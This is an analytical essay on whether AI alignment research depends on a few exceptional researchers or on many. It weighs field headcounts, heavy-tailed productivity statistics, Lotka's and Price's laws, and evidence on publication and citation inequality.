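# Heavy-tailed research productivity and whether AI alignment needs a few exceptional researchers or many

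## What the claim says and what it assumes

A small share of scientists write a large share of scientific papers and receive a large share of the citations. Some people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, conclude from this pattern that their field needs a handful of exceptional contributors more than it needs thousands of competent ones. Others answer that most alignment work today consists of experiments on existing AI models, and that these experiments need a lot of engineering, which many people can share. The disagreement affects whom funders and laboratories should pay for and whether programmes that train new researchers should grow.

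### Alignment research and the people who do it

Alignment research is the technical core of AI safety, a wider field that also includes policy and public advocacy. Several job advertisements, summarised by the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo in *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* (2026), give an idea of the daily work. OpenAI wants its alignment researchers to design experiments that check whether a model follows human intentions, and to develop ways for people to understand and oversee a model's judgements. One of Anthropic's sample projects is to train a model to defeat a safety technique and then test how well the existing defences hold up.

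These are examples of empirical safety work, in which a researcher does something to a model and looks at what happens. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates research that people can evaluate through empirical feedback or formal methods, such as mathematical proof, from the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research. An example would be working out what it means for a system far more capable than its overseers to stay open to correction, when no such system exists to test. In *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, he adds that success at alignment may require a lot of conceptual research, of which philosophy in his sense is only one part.

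The line between the two is blurry. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, objected that ordinary science also relies heavily on conceptual progress, and mentioned finding very different figures for how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed. Choosing between such figures takes an argument about what each experiment measured. Meanwhile, *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* suggests that many alignment tasks are typical software and machine-learning engineering: writing and debugging complicated code, using computing power, and getting good data.

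In September 2025, the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety, and about 500 more worked on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the figures were roughly 300 and 100. These are estimates based on each organisation's team pages, LinkedIn and published output. They count "technical AI safety", which is somewhat broader than alignment because it includes work on security and resistance to misuse. The number of technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, and at that rate would exceed 700 by the autumn of 2026. Most technical staff do empirical work. The groups that focus mainly on theory, or "agent foundations" (the mathematical study of goal-directed agents), had only about a dozen active staff in total in 2025, though some conceptual work goes on elsewhere.

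The number of contributors is probably higher, because this count omits researchers at universities and companies who do safety work without belonging to a safety organisation. Two of the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted 999 AI safety papers in 2026, and only about one in six of those with retrievable texts had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The total also depends on what counts as safety work. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (Mint, 2026), by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, reports a count by the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai, based on public profiles and websites. Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It counted 119 at Anthropic, compared with 40 in the 2025 estimate, but it used a broader definition that included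 security and the protection of users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low but declined to supply their own. The estimate of 600 or 700 is therefore best read as the size of a dedicated core of contributors.

### Two versions of the claim

There are weak and strong versions of the claim that alignment needs exceptional people more than it needs headcount.

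The weak version is that one exceptional recruit is worth many average ones. If the ratio is 50 to one, twelve exceptional recruits would add as much as 600 average ones, roughly the size of the whole technical field in 2025. The weak version does not by itself imply that anyone should stop hiring average researchers. If finding and persuading one exceptional person cost as much as employing 100 average people, a funder who accepted the 50-to-one ratio would do better to employ the 100.

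Investors in AI already behave as if something like the weak version were true. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 new laboratories, which together raised $23 billion over two years. They are part of a wave of companies started by well-known researchers who left large firms. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion within four months of its launch by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. These sums reflect what investors expect from a few well-known researchers and don't measure what those researchers will produce.

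The strong version holds that a handful of exceptional people would suffice, and that adding more people would help little or do harm. On this view, no number of average researchers can replace an exceptional one, because the thousandth average researcher contributes almost nothing or makes things worse. DeepMind's work on protein folding offers limited support for this. According to Mint, a core team of roughly a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the work that brought the company's chief executive a Nobel Prize, but the size of that team does not show how much it depended on tools and computing systems that other employees had built.

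### Heavy tails and how to measure them

Both versions start from a statistical observation, and the argument about them goes wrong easily when its terms are loose.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large values make up a large part of the total. Income is distributed this way, unlike adult height. If the tallest man on record, who stood 2.72 metres, joined 100 men of average height, the group's average height would rise by about one centimetre. If someone who earns $1 billion a year joined 100 people who earn $50,000 each, the group's average income would rise to nearly $10 million.

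The simplest measure of how heavy a tail is would be the top share, which is the fraction of total output that comes from a stated top group. If men's heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7, the tallest 1% of men account for about 1.1% of the total height. In a town of 100 earners where 99 people make $40,000 and one makes $1 million, the top 1% earns about 20% of the total income.

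Two mathematical forms come up again and again in writing on research output. The first is the log-normal distribution, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It arises when many factors multiply. Suppose a research result depends on six things, among them the choice of problem, technical skill and persistence, and suppose one researcher is 50% better than her average colleague at each. If the six contributions add up, she produces 1.5 times as much as the colleague. If they multiply, she produces 1.5⁶ times as much, or about 11 times. The spread of a log-normal depends on one number, σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. With σ = 1 and a median output of 10, about one person in six produces more than 27 and about one in 44 more than 74. The share of the total that belongs to the top fraction p is

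S(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + σ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. For σ = 1 the top 1% produce about 9% of everything.

In a power law, the frequency of a value x falls as x to a fixed negative power, x^(−α), and α is the exponent. With α = 2, doubling x always cuts the frequency to a quarter: for every 100 authors with one paper there are 25 with two and about six with four. (Lotka's law, a long-standing regularity about papers per author, has this form.) In a log-normal the same doubling thins out the numbers faster and faster as x grows, so the most extreme values are rarer than under a power law. For a continuous power law with α above 2, the top share is

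S(p) = p^((α−2)/(α−1)),

which gives the top 1% about 22% of the total when α is 2.5 and 10% when α is 3.

The two forms are hard to tell apart in real data. Benjamin Todd of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and the grantmaker Max Daniel informally reviewed the research. 80,000 Hours' summary of their review, *How much do people differ in productivity?*, notes that many papers get the distinction wrong, and that the log-normal usually seems to fit better if anything does. Todd and Daniel therefore prefer to compare top shares and leave the exact curve open. The table shows their figures for real occupations, which vary widely, alongside the worked examples.

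| Quantity | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Men's height (bell curve, as above) | 1.1% |
| Output in many ordinary jobs (80,000 Hours) | 3–4% |
| Log-normal with σ = 1 | 9% |
| Power law with α = 2.5 | 22% |
| Equity of start-up founders in a sample from the investor Y Combinator (80,000 Hours) | about 80% |

All of these shares describe ex post performance, which is output measured afterwards. Ex ante performance is the output one could have predicted beforehand. The standard illustration, which 80,000 Hours also uses, is a lottery. If there are 1,000 tickets and a single prize of $900, one ticket has all the winnings ex post, but every ticket is worth the same 90 cents ex ante.

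Success in research presumably depends on both ability and luck. For example, a field might have 100 researchers, each of whom makes either one breakthrough or none. Ten strong researchers each have a 20% chance of a breakthrough, and the other 90 each have a 2% chance. A strong researcher is therefore worth ten of the others in expectation, but the 90 still account for nearly half of the expected breakthroughs (1.8 of 3.8). Since only about four people would make a breakthrough on average, someone who saw only the results would conclude that the other 96 had been unnecessary.

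### The five premises

The step from unequal output to a policy of seeking a few exceptional people takes five premises.

1. Output is very unequal. The top 1% of researchers produce many times their proportional share, whether one counts papers, citations or discoveries.
2. The inequality reflects lasting differences between people. Those at the top would mostly be at the top again with another project, another employer and another run of luck.
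3. Numbers cannot make up for quality. A hundred people who can each carry 20 kilograms can between them move two tonnes, but a hundred people who can each jump 1.5 metres cannot between them clear a bar at 2.2. On this premise, research that matters is like the high jump. The opposite case is parallelizable work, which people can split up and do at the same time, so that more of them finish it sooner.
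4. Exceptional people can be recognised or attracted. Either someone can pick them out before they have done their best work, or the field can make itself into a place where they choose to come.
5. Alignment's decisive problems are of the kind where all this holds. Most of the evidence on the other premises comes from older sciences, and a person could accept every one of them for pure mathematics while denying that alignment resembles it.

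The weak version of the claim assumes that output is unequal and that differences between people last. If they don't last, an "exceptional recruit" is only someone who was lucky last time. The weak version also assumes that alignment resembles other research closely enough for the comparison to carry over, though some of the work can be routine. It does not assume that numbers cannot make up for quality, and it fits poorly with that premise, because saying that one researcher is worth twenty others implies that twenty others could do as much. If it is used as hiring advice, it must also assume that exceptional researchers can be recognized in advance. 80,000 Hours recommends investing a great deal in advertising and selection where performance is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, and considers selection less vital where tails are thinner or performance is harder to predict.

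The strong version needs all five premises, several of them in a stronger form. Nearly all of the value has to come from a tiny group. If the top 1% produced only a tenth of the total, output would be very unequal, but the other nine tenths would still be worth having. The high-jump picture has to hold for almost everything that matters. The claim that adding people does harm also assumes that newcomers set the field back more than they advance it, for instance by taking up its best people's time or by drawing money and attention towards weak work.

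The strong version of the claim depends on being able to recognize exceptional researchers in advance. Suppose that one recruit in 100 is exceptional and nobody can tell beforehand which one. A field that wants six exceptional researchers then has to recruit about 600 people to find them. A handful of people might still end up solving the problem, but it would be wrong to advise the field that further people add little, since any newcomer might be one of the handful.

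The two camps disagree most directly over the premise about alignment itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two alignment researchers who argue that a few exceptional people are important, hold that the decisive problems are conceptual. Andy Jones of Anthropic, who has argued that safety needs more engineers, is thinking of large experiments on real models. The two sides could therefore accept the same statistics on scientific productivity and still disagree about whom to hire.

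## How unevenly papers are spread across researchers

Most of the evidence for the first premise, that research output is very unequal, comes from counting papers. This is a crude measure, since a routine result and the founding result of a field each count as one. But papers are easy to count, and the records go back more than a century.

### Lotka's count of chemists and physicists

The mathematician Alfred Lotka published the best-known early count of papers per researcher in 1926. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016) reconstructed his method in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*. Lotka counted the entries for each personal name under the letters A and B in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which gave him 6,891 chemists and 22,934 works. He did the same with the name index of a history of physics up to 1900, which gave him 1,325 physicists and 3,398 works. The history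 listed only outstanding contributions, and Lotka hoped it would capture quality as well as volume. He credited joint papers only to the senior author.

About 58% of the chemists had a single entry. Lotka plotted the share of authors with n papers against n, with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that a power law would appear as a straight line. The slope of the best-fitting line gave him the exponent, which was 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. He settled on two. Lotka's law, in this form, is that the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, authors with one paper must make up 6/π², or 61%, of the total. Out of 1,000 authors about 608 have one paper, 152 have two, 68 have three and 38 have four. (It is easy to take a quarter of all 1,000 authors by mistake and report 250 with two papers, as Bensman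 and Smolinsky do.)

Lotka fitted his line only to chemists with up to 30 entries and physicists with up to 17. The most prolific chemist, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346 entries, and the most prolific physicist had 48. Above the cutoffs there were so few people that the counts were erratic. The cuts removed 17% of the chemists' works and 13% of the physicists', all by the very people who matter to an argument about exceptional researchers. Lotka remarked in a footnote that there were somewhat more very prolific authors than his inverse-square law implied. That seems to be wrong, at least for the chemists. The law implies about 137 chemists with 31 or more works each, but the 3,818 works he left out can come from at most 123.

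Bensman and Smolinsky add that statisticians now consider the straight-line method unreliable. The extreme values fluctuate too much to fit well, and it is hard to know over what range a power law holds.

### Price's square-root law

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a more extreme pattern, in which half of all papers in a field come from the square root of its number of authors. In a field of 100 people, ten would write half the papers. In a field of 10,000, 100 people would, so the share of people writing half the papers would fall from 10% to 1%. Mingers and Leydesdorff (2015), in *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics*, state that Price's law can be derived from Lotka's, but this is true only if we assume that the most prolific author writes an enormous number of papers.

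Suppose A authors have one paper each and A/n² authors have n papers. The authors with n papers have then written n × A/n² = A/n papers between them. If the most prolific author has K papers, the total is

A × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) ≈ A × (ln K + 0.577).

This sum grows by the same number of papers each time K doubles, so the number of people who wrote half the papers depends heavily on K. The sum reaches half its total at m ≈ 0.75√K papers per author. The roughly A/m authors with more than m papers wrote the other half. If K grows in proportion to the size of the field, m grows with the square root of the field, and so does A/m, which is Price's law. If K stays fixed, because nobody can write more than a few hundred papers, the group that writes half is a constant fraction of the field and Price's law no longer holds.

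The table works this out for 1,000 authors under two assumptions about the maximum.

| | Maximum of 608 papers | Maximum of 25 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with one paper | about 610 | about 620 |
| All papers | about 4,250 | about 2,380 |
| Smallest group that wrote half | 32 authors, with 19 or more papers each | 141 authors: 113 with five or more papers and 28 of those with four |

The square root of 1,000 is 31.6, so Price's law holds almost exactly in the first column and is off by a factor of more than four in the second. There is an argument from Lotka's law for each maximum. The number of authors with n or more papers is about 608/n, which falls to one at n = 608. The number with exactly n papers is 608/n², which falls to one near n = 25. A maximum of 25 is too low, because the law still puts about 24 people above it. But the higher maximum becomes absurdly large as the number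 of authors grows. For Lotka's 6,891 chemists, it would be about 4,200 papers in ten years, or more than one a day. With Abderhalden's real maximum of 346, the inverse-square law attributes half of the papers to about 290 chemists, whereas Price's law predicts 83.

### How the two laws do against data

Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"*, worked out the distribution Price's law would require and found no empirical support for it. In Lotka's own data on chemists, the 83 most prolific authors wrote less than 20% of the papers.

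Nicholls (1988), in *Price's square root law*, examined 50 data sets and also found that the most prolific authors, numbering the square root of the total, wrote well under half of the papers. In some of the data sets, more than half of the papers came from people who had written only one. Other studies he cited suggested that about 15% of authors produce half of the papers. Lotka's law fit much better if the exponent could differ from two. Nicholls found that about 2.5 suited the sciences and humanities and about 3 the social sciences. A higher exponent means a thinner tail, with fewer very prolific authors. Claims that a field follows the exact inverse-square law deserve some suspicion. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, disputed two of them, for the humanities and for map librarianship.

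*Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina, 2019) is the test closest in subject to alignment. It covers 9,734 papers from 2008 to 2017, by 23,460 different authors, found by searching Web of Science for "artificial intelligence". An exponent of 2.84 fitted the data closely. The paper also concludes that an exponent of two fits, but its own test contradicts this, because the largest gap between the inverse-square curve and the data was 0.20, about eleven times the test's threshold for rejecting a fit.

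With an exponent of 2.84, one-paper authors make up 81% of all authors, because 1 + 1/2^2.84 + 1/3^2.84 + … adds up to 1.237, and 1/1.237 is 0.81. To find their share of the work, we multiply each term by its number of papers, which lowers the exponent to 1.84. That sum is about 1.825, so one-paper authors supply about 55% of all authorships (an authorship is one name on one paper). In the actual counts, they supplied about 60%. Price's law predicts that the 153 most prolific authors would supply half of all authorships, but they supplied about 5%. The most prolific 7,600 or so, nearly a third of everyone who published, were needed to reach half.

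These figures probably make AI papers look more evenly spread across researchers than they were. A researcher who wrote thirty papers on neural networks, only one of which matched the search, would be counted as having written one. The figures are strong evidence against Price's law, whose prediction is off by a factor of ten, but weak evidence about how prolific the leading AI researchers are.

### Thirty years of Polish science

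Much better data come from Kwiek and Roszka (2024), who followed 152,043 scientists in Poland across 15 disciplines and their 587,558 articles from 1992 to 2021. They divided the thirty years into six-year periods, ranked the scientists within each discipline and period, and added up the output of those at the top. They gave every co-author full credit for an article but weighted each article by its journal's standing, so that one in a journal at the 90th percentile counted as 0.9 and one at the 10th percentile or below as 0.1.

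| Discipline | Top 1%, 2016–2021 | Top 10%, 2016–2021 | Top 10%, range over the five periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.9% | 39.3% | 36–42% |
| Computer science | 12.0% | 45.0% | 40–46% |
| Physics and astronomy | 11.6% | 45.1% | 44–47% |
| Medicine | 11.9% | 49.0% | 46–50% |
| Pharmacology and pharmacy | 13.2% | 58.1% | 52–62% |
| All 15 disciplines | 10.8% | 45.5% | 44–47% |

The top 1% wrote about a tenth of the papers, and each of them wrote on average as much as twelve scientists from the remaining 99%. That gap is large but far short of 50 to one, and these shares don't support the strong version of the claim. If the 700 or so people in technical AI safety followed the pattern of Polish computer science, the 70 most prolific would write 45% of the papers, whereas under Price's law 26 people would write half.

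The shares also fit a log-normal distribution better than a power law. Under a power law, the top 1% would hold the square of the top 10%'s share, which here is 0.455², or 21%. They actually hold half of that, so the extreme tail in this population is thinner than a power law would make it. A log-normal distribution that gives the top 10% the right share (σ = 1.17) gives the top 1% about 12%, which is much closer.

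Some of the inequality is between beginners and veterans. The count includes doctoral students who have published once, and 58% of the scientists active in 2016–2021 had been publishing for less than ten years. Members of the top 10% produced 23% of that junior group's publications, and 62% of those by scientists with at least thirty years' experience. Comparing people at the same career stage would therefore change who counts as exceptional.

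Kwiek and Roszka do not explain why output is more concentrated in pharmacology than in mathematics. One plausible reason is that the head of a pharmacology laboratory can put her name to the experiments of a dozen people, while a mathematician has to think through most of her papers alone or with one or two others. Chance may also play a part, because the pharmacology group contained only 375 to 535 scientists, so its top 1% was four or five people. The top 1%'s share in pharmacology varied between 9% and 19%, but the top 10%'s share exceeded that of mathematics by at least 11 percentage points in every period, which is hard to attribute to chance. The comparison is relevant to the debate about alignment because mathematics is the usual example of a science that depends on individual brilliance, yet its papers are spread more evenly than those of the laboratory sciences. However, the number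 of papers may be a particularly poor measure of brilliance in mathematics.

Exceptional researchers may write better papers as well as more of them. Kwiek and Roszka (2026) partly tested this in *Top performers and top journals* by using a much steeper weighting, the journal's percentile raised to the power 2.5. An article in a journal at the 90th percentile then counts for more than four times as much as one in a journal at the 50th, compared with 1.8 times under the earlier weighting. The top 10% of researchers still produced between about a third and somewhat over half of the weighted output in most disciplines and periods, and mathematics and computer science remained among the more equal fields.

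The same work shows that the most productive scientists stand out mainly at the top of the journal hierarchy. In computer science in 2016–2021, the average member of the top 10% placed 46% of their articles in the highest-ranked tenth of journals, compared with 28% for everyone else. The two groups looked much alike in the lower half of the hierarchy. This comparison is partly circular, because the ranking used to select the top 10% already rewarded articles in prestigious journals. A journal's standing is also only a rough guide to the value of any one article in it, and citations to individual papers are far more unequal.

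### Who gets the credit for a joint paper

All these results depend on how one divides credit among coauthors. Lotka credited only the senior author. Full counting credits each author with a whole paper, and fractional counting credits each of k authors with 1/k of a paper. For example, a laboratory might publish twelve papers, each signed by its head and three of its twelve junior researchers, while a theorist publishes three papers alone.

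| | Senior author only | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the laboratory | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Each junior researcher | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Theorist working alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Lotka's rule credits the head with all of the laboratory's work. Lotka recognised this problem and suggested treating people like Abderhalden separately, because their totals were not the product of one person. Full counting ranks the theorist with a junior researcher, while fractional counting ranks her with the head. Within the laboratory, the head gets a quarter of the credit under either method. The choice between them matters only where teams differ in size. Kwiek and Roszka also ran their analysis with fractional counting and found very similar patterns. This may be because they compared people within disciplines and had removed papers with more than 100 authors, which would reduce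 differences in team size.

Martin, Ball and colleagues (2013), in *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing*, studied about 460,000 papers from the *Physical Review* journals published between 1893 and 2009. Only 0.7% had more than fifty authors, and most of those papers came from experimental particle physics. But when the researchers excluded them, only one of the fifty most prolific authors stayed in the top fifty. Big collaborations publish a lot because they have many members, and full counting credits every member with every paper. A search for exceptional physicists by paper count would therefore mostly have found members of large teams.

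Fractional counting removed almost all of the effect of large collaborations, but the most productive 20% of authors still accounted for about 80% of the output. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone produces the same amount and approaches 1 when one person produces everything, was 0.70. Output was more unequal than in the Polish figures, probably in part because Martin and colleagues added up whole careers. Someone who publishes steadily for forty years builds a much larger lead over a person who leaves after a doctorate than they could in six years.

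Fractional counting still assumes that a paper's coauthors contributed equally. It gives a laboratory head who supplied the idea for all twelve papers the same credit as one who supplied only the money, and that difference is crucial to judging whether a few people are indispensable.

### Price's law and the growth of AI safety

Under Price's law, the square root of the number of researchers in a field produce half of its output. Some people who have tried to forecast progress in AI safety infer that output will grow only linearly as headcount grows exponentially, so recruitment on any realistic scale would achieve rather little.

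First, the algebra is wrong, because the square root of an exponentially growing quantity also grows exponentially, at half the rate. The technical safety field is growing by about 21% a year, so the square root of its headcount grows by 10% a year, and output proportional to that square root would double roughly every seven years. Output would grow linearly only if it followed the logarithm of headcount, and Price's law uses the square root.

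The more basic mistake is to read Price's law, which describes shares of papers, as a claim about the total number. If 100 researchers write 500 papers, the law assigns 250 of them to the top ten. If the field grows to 400 people, the law assigns half of the papers to the top twenty, but that is equally compatible with a total of 600 papers or 5,000. To forecast the total, one has to assume that each member of the core keeps producing the same amount as the field grows. In the one case where Price's law does follow from Lotka's, that assumption is false. Going from 1,000 authors to 4,000 doubles the core from 32 people to about 65, but it multiplies the number of papers by nearly five, from about 4,250 to about 20,400, because a larger population contains more extreme individuals and the members of its core write more papers each. Under Lotka's law with a fixed maximum output per author,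 four times as many people means four times as many authors at every level of output, and therefore four times as many papers.

In real fields, the number of papers has grown roughly in proportion to the number of authors. In the *Physical Review* data, the number of authors doubled every 10.4 years and the number of papers every 11.8 years, so papers increased by about 84% each time the number of authors doubled. A square-root rule would have given 41%. In the data Kwiek and Roszka used in 2026, the number of Polish scientists rose 4.8-fold between the first and last six-year periods and the number of articles rose 5.5-fold, although the database also added journals over those years.

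More papers do not necessarily mean more progress, and each additional safety researcher may still contribute less than the one before, for instance if the field solves its most tractable problems first. Testing this requires evidence on what extra researchers add, which can't be worked out from how total output is divided among researchers.

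## How unevenly citations are spread, and what they measure

Citation counts are the usual way to give a founding result more weight than a routine one. People often confuse how citations are distributed across papers with how they are distributed across researchers. Suppose each of ten researchers writes ten papers, one with 91 citations and nine with one citation each. The top 10% of papers then hold 91% of the citations, but every researcher has exactly 100. The argument for exceptional people depends on a skew across researchers, which a skew across papers does not establish.

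### Citations per paper

Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, compared citations to articles in 14 fields. Articles from 1999 had about six citations on average in aerospace engineering and mathematics, and 39 in developmental biology. But when they divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions for all the fields were nearly the same. By this measure, an aerospace article with 20 citations (3.5 times its field's average) ranks above a developmental biology article with 100 (2.6 times).

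The common curve was close to a log-normal with σ² = 1.3, or σ = 1.14. In such a distribution, the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of the citations, the top 10% receive about 44%, and the median paper receives about half the average number. These shares may be too low, because the fit left out papers with less than a tenth of the average number of citations.

A larger test, *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011), also found that many fields have similar curves, but it found too many exceptions to call the pattern universal. Most citation inequality lies within fields. *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality of Differences in Citation Practices* (Crespo, Li and Ruiz–Castillo, 2013) estimated that differences between 22 fields accounted for only 14% of the inequality among 4.4 million articles. Citations are also spread unequally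 within single journals. *Science deserves to be judged by its contents, not by its wrapping* gives examples in which half of a journal's articles receive about a fifth of its citations.

Even one famous scientist's papers differ enormously in how often they are cited. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) examined 15 Nobel laureates and found that on average the top 1% of a laureate's papers received 30% of the citations, while the less-cited half received 2.7%. For Yann LeCun, a leading machine-learning researcher also in the sample, six or seven of 658 papers received 54% of nearly 500,000 citations. Frahm, Shepelyansky and a colleague were in the sample too, and the top 1% of their papers received between 6% and 11% of their citations. A scientist may therefore rank among the most cited because of a handful of papers, which leaves a lot of room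 for luck. However, the sample consists mostly of people chosen for their fame, and one hugely popular paper is a common way to become famous.

### Log-normal or power law

The log-normal describes most papers well, but the argument about exceptional people concerns the extremes, where it is hard to tell a log-normal from a power law. On a logarithmic plot like Lotka's, a log-normal curves where a power law runs straight, but it bends slowly. For the log-normal above, the slope at x times the average is

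−1 − (ln x + 0.65)/1.3,

so it steepens only from −2.7 at five times the average to −3.8 at twenty times. In a sample of 10,000 papers, about 240 would exceed five times the average and only seven would exceed twenty times. With so few points, the bend is easy to mistake for random scatter around a straight line.

The statistical test most often used instead comes from Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman. It has four steps.

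1. Choose the threshold x_min above which the power law is supposed to hold. For each candidate threshold, fit a power law to the values above it, and keep the threshold at which the fitted and actual cumulative curves differ least.
2. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α that makes the observed data most probable. For n continuous values above the threshold, this gives α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min).
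3. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law and fit each one in the same way. If the real data deviate from their fit more than nearly all of the artificial sets do from theirs, reject the power law.
4. Fit a log-normal to the same tail and compare how probable each form makes the data. If the difference is small relative to its sampling error, the data cannot decide between them.

The last step is necessary because a log-normal tail can easily pass the third.

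Evidence on the shape of the citation distribution is mixed. *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti, 2016) grouped papers by institution and by journal. According to *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, a log-normal distribution fitted both sets except in the tail, which looked more like a power law. Part of that heavier tail may come from mixing fields. A university publishes both developmental biology and mathematics, and dividing by the university's average does not remove the difference in citation rates between them.

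The table compares the log-normal above with a power law that has an exponent of 3 and the same average, to show how much the choice between them matters.

| | Log-normal, σ² = 1.3 | Power law, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% | 12% | 10% |
| Share of the top one in 10,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Share of the top one in a million | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Typical maximum among 10,000 papers | 36 times the average | 50 times |
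| Typical maximum among 10 million papers | about 200 times the average | about 1,600 times |

The log-normal and the power law give nearly the same figure for the top 1%, but their figures for the most-cited paper in ten million differ eightfold. If researchers' contributions were distributed like citations, this difference would matter to someone who hoped to recruit the best scientist in the world, but much less within a small field. Among 700 people, roughly the number in technical AI safety, the top person would contribute about 16 times the average under the log-normal and 13 times under the power law. Lowering the power law's exponent to 2.5 would raise its figure to 26, so in a field of this size the exponent matters more than the choice between the two forms.

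### Citations per researcher

*Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) covers 4 million authors and 26 million papers. The top 1% of authors held 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.65 to 0.70. The average author in the top 1% therefore had 16 times as many citations as the average author outside it in 2000, and 26 times as many in 2015. The corresponding ratio for papers in Poland was 12, so citations are much more concentrated than publications. For the ratio to reach 50, the top 1% would have to hold about a third of all citations.

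These figures are also evidence against a power law that covers all researchers. If citations followed a power law with a Gini coefficient of 0.70, the top 1% of researchers would receive 44% of them. A log-normal distribution with the same coefficient predicts about 20%, which is close to the actual share.

Larger teams may have contributed to the rising share, so it does not necessarily mean that the best scientists have pulled further ahead in ability. Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) points out that teams grew over the same period, and that senior researchers may collect the citations of the teams they lead. Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* also lists larger teams as a possible cause, but says the link needs further research.

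Frahm and Shepelyansky found that the top 1% of scientists at Princeton held 21% of the university's citations, and the top 1% at Cambridge held 20%. Across the eight institutions they examined, the share ranged from 14% to 30%. The agreement with the global figure is partly accidental, because they dropped everyone with fewer than 500 citations and subtracted 500 from everyone else. The subtraction exaggerates differences among the remaining scientists, since those with 600 and 1,000 citations count as having 100 and 500.

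### What citations measure

There is decent evidence that citations tell us something about researchers. In *Quality versus quantity in scientific impact*, Kaur, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) separated how much a person publishes from how often the papers are cited. For each of nearly a million author records, they built 1,000 "clones" with the same number of papers in the same years and disciplines, and gave each clone's paper the citation count of a randomly chosen paper from that year and discipline. They then compared each researcher's h-index, the largest number h such that h of her papers have at least h citations each, with those of her clones. About 23% of researchers scored more than two standard deviations above their clones' average, whereas chance alone would put only 2% or 3% there.

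Nobel laureates, whom committees choose without counting citations, mostly scored very high. Some, such as the economist Ronald Coase, had modest h-indices but still far exceeded their clones. Winning the prize attracts citations, but the pattern also held for the 2012 laureates, whose citations were counted that spring, before they won. This shows that outstanding scientists tend to be well cited, but not that well-cited scientists tend to be outstanding, since more than 200,000 people in the data scored above two standard deviations. Comparing scientists with their clones also can't separate the effect of good work from that of a famous name or a well-known university, either of which could raise the citation counts of all of someone's papers.

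Some distortions are easy to correct. Dividing a paper's citations by its field's average removes most of the difference between fields such as mathematics and biology. Radicchi and colleagues found that this average has little to do with the field's size. That makes sense if papers mostly cite others in their own field, because each reference one paper makes is a citation another receives. The average then depends on the length of reference lists and the field's growth. Size does limit how far the most-cited paper exceeds the average, though. The most-cited of 266 articles in agricultural economics had six times the average, while the most-cited of 9,761 in microbiology had 37 times.

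Fashion is harder to correct for. *Massive covidization of research citations and the citation elite* (Ioannidis, Bendavid and colleagues, 2022) found that 98 of the 100 most-cited papers published in 2020 and 2021 were related to COVID-19. Much of that work was urgent, but it is hard to believe that the rest of science produced only two papers of comparable value. Location also affects citations. *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries doing similar research* (Gomez, Herman and Parigi, 2022) compared citations with how similar the papers' abstracts were, and found that some countries receive more citations than the content of their papers would suggest.

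Being cited also leads to more citations. In Price's 1976 model, a paper gains citations at a rate proportional to the number it already has. Copying references would be enough to produce this. If authors pick a random paper and copy a reference from its list, a paper that appears in 20 lists is about 20 times as likely to be chosen as one that appears in only one. A small early lead between two equally good papers can then become a large one. The model implies that the oldest papers should have the most citations. Martin and colleagues found that this was false for the *Physical Review* as a whole, though they cite some evidence that the model works within subfields. They also found that authors tend to cite people who have cited them, and that about 20% of citations went to papers sharing an author with the citing paper.

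Language models may add a new form of copying. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that when researchers repeatedly asked models for references, the real papers they suggested were often the same ones. The highest average repetition score was 0.58, meaning 100 such references would contain 42 different titles. The effect on citation counts depends on how many authors use these suggestions.

Popularity is a worse guide to quality where quality is hard to check. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated scientists who built small neural-network "theories" of an artificial world and copied parts of each other's. The scientists could see how well a theory fitted the data collected so far, but not how well it described the world. When they strongly preferred theories that looked successful, the worst theories improved and the best ones got worse. When the theories were complex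 enough, a scientist's influence had no detectable relation to her theory's real accuracy. Real scientists have other ways to judge an idea, but the mechanism seems relevant to conceptual alignment work, which often can't be tested by experiment.

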